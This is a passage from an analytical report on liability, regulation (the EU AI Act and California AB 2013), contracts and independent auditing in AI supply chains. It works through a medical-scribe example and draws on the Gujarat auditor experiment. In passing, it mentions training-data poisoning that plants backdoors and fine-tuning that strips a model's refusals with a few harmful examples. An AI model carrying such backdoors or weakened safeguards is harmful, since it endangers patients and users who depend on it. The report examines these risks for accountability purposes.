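Hospital C can compare its notes with the originals, A can search its training data, and B can test the finished app. Whether they do depends largely on who pays for the checks and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

### Why careful suppliers may not get paid for care

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can break down when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but his argument applies at least as well to datasets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carefully checked file of notes costs a vendor $100,000 to produce and is worth $150,000 to B. A carelessly checked file costs $60,000 and is worth $80,000. B can't tell them apart, so it will pay no more than their average value.

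If half the files on the market come from careful vendors, B will pay up to $115,000. At that price a careful vendor makes $15,000 and a careless one makes $55,000, so vendors have a strong incentive to be careless. Once only one file in five comes from a careful vendor, B will pay at most $94,000. Careful vendors then lose money on every sale and leave the market.

Better records could help, and Friedman and Leiserson give this as an economic reason for AI bills of materials. But a careless vendor's records can look as good as a careful vendor's, so they help only if somebody can check them.

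The patient is in an even weaker position than B. If the app leaves out an allergy, the patient suffers the harm but has no contract with A, B or C, and those firms have little reason to consider the patient's losses when they negotiate. Liability law can change that. An EU directive adopted in 2024, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without having a contract with them. The directive covers software and defective components, so a claim could reach A as well as B. It is less clear whether a training dataset counts as a component.

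### The least-cost avoider

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should put the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi added that a court only has to decide which party was in the best position to weigh the costs and act. It doesn't have to work out which precautions were worthwhile.

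Hospital C is clearly the least-cost avoider in the case of the export program that deletes "null" from test results. Comparing 300 exported notes with the originals might cost C $3,000. The same comparison might cost B $10,000 because B doesn't have the originals. Doctors at the clinic would need about 1,700 hours a year to recheck 200,000 notes at half a minute each.

Other faults are harder to assign:

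| Fault | Who can probably avoid it most cheaply | What complicates the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients never agreed to share their notes | The data vendor | The vendor may be too small to pay compensation |
| Poisoned web pages plant a backdoor in the base model | A, which holds the training data | A may have no affordable way to find a few hundred documents |
| Fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards | B, or A if it runs the job | A knows the original model and B knows the intended use |
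| A clinic uses an adult app for children | The clinic | The clinic needs a clear warning from B |

Calabresi's principle puts liability on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. It is hard to apply when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, because both the base-model supplier and the fine-tuner need to take care. A supplier that never pays for harm has little reason to document how its model fails, and a fine-tuner that never pays has little reason to test its app. One solution is to make the fine-tuner liable for the finished app and give the supplier a separate duty to inform the fine-tuner, which is roughly what European law does.

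A court may also be unable to tell who caused the harm. Hopkins and colleagues point out that separable parts make it easier to trace a failure and assign liability, but the parts of an AI system blend together. They add that control is spread across organizations, so one firm might update its model and break another's app without either intending it.

The least-cost avoider can change with the number of customers. In the earlier example, A's check costs $200,000 and each buyer's costs $20,000, so A becomes the cheaper checker once it has more than ten customers.

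### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. B's app would probably be high-risk if it were a medical device that needs certification by an outside body, but a scribe that only transcribes may not count as a medical device.

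Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If B turned A's general assistant into a high-risk medical product, B would take over as provider of that product, and A would have to help B comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies what this help includes. A must supply adequate technical documentation, tell B about known limitations and failure modes, and give B targeted access for testing. McDermid and colleagues similarly advise suppliers to tell customers how their models tend to fail. However, A owes B none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

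Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a system, model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplied items covered and made breaches of these duties subject to fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. It's hard to see how someone who publishes open weights could sign an agreement with every developer who downloads them, unless the license itself counts.

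Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, A must give documentation to firms that build on its model, covering the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, including where the data came from and how A curated it. B therefore has a right to some information A might otherwise withhold, but A writes the documentation, and B still has no right to inspect the data itself.

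| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for firms that build on the model (Article 53) | The model's provider, with an exemption for some open models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content (Article 53) | The model's provider, even if the model is open | As above |
| Help for a firm that takes over as provider (Article 25) | The system's first provider | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
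| Written agreements with suppliers (Article 25) | The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | As above |

Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53. The dates for Article 25 come from the 2026 amendments, which postponed most high-risk rules from August 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If B is already selling its app when the high-risk rules take effect in 2028, they will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Article 25, where medical-device law gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

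### When a fine-tuner counts as a model provider

B might also become the provider of a new general-purpose model by fine-tuning A's. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats anything A does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so A must keep its documentation up to date. Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

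Developers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Suppose A trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The threshold for B is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. B fine-tunes all the weights on 100,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens:

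6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

B would need about 17,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. The law firm Freshfields explains that if B can't find out or estimate how much computing A used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 2,300 times what B used.

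The European Commission chose a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a model provider's duties. A firm that crosses it must document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The threshold is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten harmful examples, and a firm could do the same to A's model while staying far below the threshold. The high-risk rules could still apply to the finished product, but only if its purpose is on the Act's list.

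### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data if Californians can use the system. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the summary must cover at least 12 topics. These topics include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the data contains personal information.

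The law has no computing threshold. A developer that fine-tunes a system and materially changes what it does may have to publish a summary of its own. But the law excludes systems made for a hospital's medical staff, so it might not cover B's app.

A summary can help spot problems but does little to rule them out. An illustrator could learn which dataset a developer used and when it collected the data, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A summary also won't reveal 250 poisoned documents in the training data.

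Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force.

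### What contracts add

B can get more from a contract than the law gives it. The main terms are:

- **Warranties.** Hospital C promises that certain statements are true, for instance that its patients agreed to share their notes. B can claim damages if they are false.
- **Audit rights.** B or an outside expert may examine C's records and processes.
- **Notice of changes.** A must warn B before it updates the model or switches an important dataset.
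- **Indemnities.** The supplier agrees to cover specified losses, such as a patient's claim against B for using records without permission.

The law firm DLA Piper recommends settling in advance who can explain the model, who controls updates and who will help with regulatory assessments. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, from the law firm Foley, adds that a supplier should have to obtain the same promises from its own suppliers. Otherwise C could promise to report every change without having the same promise from its export contractor.

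Foley gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after an update. Without records of the model, its data and its changes, the manufacturer can't tell whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary decline in performance. Foley also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be strong enough evidence for a major lawsuit. B should therefore use its audit rights before anything goes wrong.

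### Where contracts fail

An indemnity is worth no more than the supplier can pay. Suppose a fault in a vendor's data would cost B $2 million, and a $10,000 check would cut the chance of a fault from 2% to 0.8%. The check is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by $24,000. But a vendor with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so the check saves it only $2,400 on average. The vendor therefore has no financial reason to pay for the check, even if the contract makes it liable for the full loss.

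B could require the vendor to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay the full $2 million has good reason to insist on the $10,000 check. B could also pay for the check directly, which is simpler if few insurers understand the risk.

An anonymous uploader is worse, because B has nobody to sue. Whoever ran the Mir2k account, whose model files hid a Windows trojan, would not have honored a warranty. Models and datasets under open licenses normally come "as is", with no promise that they work or are safe. That's reasonable when a volunteer gives something away, but B has to treat the item as unchecked.

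A large base-model supplier can offer the same standard terms to thousands of customers, and a small app developer with little bargaining power may have to accept them or go elsewhere. A rule like Article 53 of the EU AI Act helps most in such cases, because the developer gets the documentation without having to negotiate for it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

If a company can't judge its suppliers, an outside auditor could do it instead. But the supplier often chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor may lose the client by reporting bad news, and a reputation for leniency can attract more clients.

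Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Its safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for false reports, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants were paying auditors less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

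The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers put about half of them into a new system, chosen at random, with these rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
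- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of their figures were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such false reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the difference was not just due to which auditors took part.

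About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they faced the regulator's harshest penalties, which could include cutting off their electricity.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the rules as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue plausibly that each rule depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and accept a bribe as well. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. An auditor assigned at random may still invent the readings if the fee doesn't cover the work.

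### High marks before a fatal outbreak

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to many large food companies. In 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a food-inspection firm, rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Later that year people across the country began to fall ill with *Salmonella*. US health authorities counted 714 cases and said the infections may have contributed to nine deaths.

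The peanut company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to examine the plant, and the audit didn't require him to test for *Salmonella*. Investigators later found that the company had shipped products after its own tests detected the bacteria, and had sent customers false laboratory certificates. In 2015 a court sentenced its former head, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

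This one notorious case can't show how often such audits fail, but it illustrates what the Gujarat rules are meant to prevent. An auditor chosen by someone else, who arrived unannounced and took samples, would have had a much better chance of finding the problem.

### What carries over to AI suppliers

Suppliers of data and models shouldn't choose their own auditors. A group of buyers, or a regulator, could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each supplier at random and pay the auditors from a common fund. Certifying auditors isn't enough, since Gujarat's certified pollution auditors still often underreported emissions when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

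Back-checks should be easier for files than for factories. In Gujarat the second visit typically came ten days after the first, by which time a plant's pollution might have changed. With a dataset or a set of weights, a second auditor can examine the same file and confirm the match by its hash. If the two auditors disagree about how many records lack consent, at least one of them must be wrong.

Many AI faults, though, can't be measured the way a meter measures pollution. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a medical model is safe, and both may miss the same backdoor. If auditors earn a bonus for matching the back-check, they may all run the same popular benchmark. It is better to pay them for finding planted faults, much as B can test a vendor's filters.

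Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. There may be few organizations that can examine a large base model, and some of those will have worked for its maker.

Somebody also has to act on the results. Plants in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report, but CTPAT, the US customs program for trusted firms, shows that officials can easily record incidents without withdrawing a firm's privileges. Buyers could agree to stop buying from a supplier that fails a check, provided they first take legal advice on competition law.

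### Cost, concentration and secrets

Checks cost small suppliers a larger share of their revenue. A $50,000 audit would cost a data vendor with annual sales of $1 million 5% of its revenue, but one with sales of $100 million only 0.05%. Small vendors may leave the market, and the remaining few can raise their prices. Concentration is also a safety problem, because a fault that gets past the checks at one large vendor reaches more products.

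A common fund can both ease this and keep auditors independent. In the example, a levy of 0.1% of sales would raise $1,000 from the small vendor and $100,000 from the large one, just enough to audit both. The large vendor would probably object to paying for its rival's audit. Buyers could contribute instead, since they benefit from having more vendors to choose from.

The 2026 EU amendments let small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", submit simpler documentation for high-risk systems. They also require quality management to be proportionate to a firm's size. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cautions that the simpler format does not lower the standard. Unclear rules can also be expensive. Friedman and Leiserson warn that firms unsure of what a bill of materials must contain may collect a lot of data that does little to reduce risk.

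Open projects are harder to accommodate because they may have no revenue. Under Article 53, providers of free and open models don't have to write documentation for customers, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. This seems a fair compromise. B gets less information from the suppliers with whom it has no contract, but it can examine the weights. Cheap measures, such as signing files and publishing hashes, are reasonable to expect even from volunteers, and model hubs can pay for the malware scans.

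Trade secrets are a more serious objection than some advocates of disclosure admit. In its lawsuit, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the law, replies that xAI obtained much of this material from other people. That is a good answer for an individual drawing or article, but competitors can still benefit from knowing which sources a developer chose and how it mixed them.

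But not everyone needs the same detail. The EU already distinguishes between a summary for the public, documentation for customers and fuller records for regulators. When a supplier won't give its customer the details, Foley suggests an independent security review or disclosure under stricter confidentiality terms. An auditor with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for thieves, as Mercor was, so it should examine the data on the supplier's own systems where possible.

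### Buyers who stop checking

A buyer may see a good audit report and drop its own checks. Kellogg relied on audits of its supplier, the Peanut Corporation, that the supplier itself had paid for, and later had to recall its own products. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006 and turned the company down as a supplier both times.

The earlier model of residual risk shows how this could make an upstream check harmful. In the bottom row of that table, the risk was 0.035 with only B's final check. If B then dropped that check because of A's new certificate, the risk would rise to 0.038.

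The best protection is to keep B responsible for the finished app, whatever A has certified, as the EU does when B takes over as provider. Clinics can help by asking B for test results on the exact version they are buying and refusing to accept A's certificate as a substitute.
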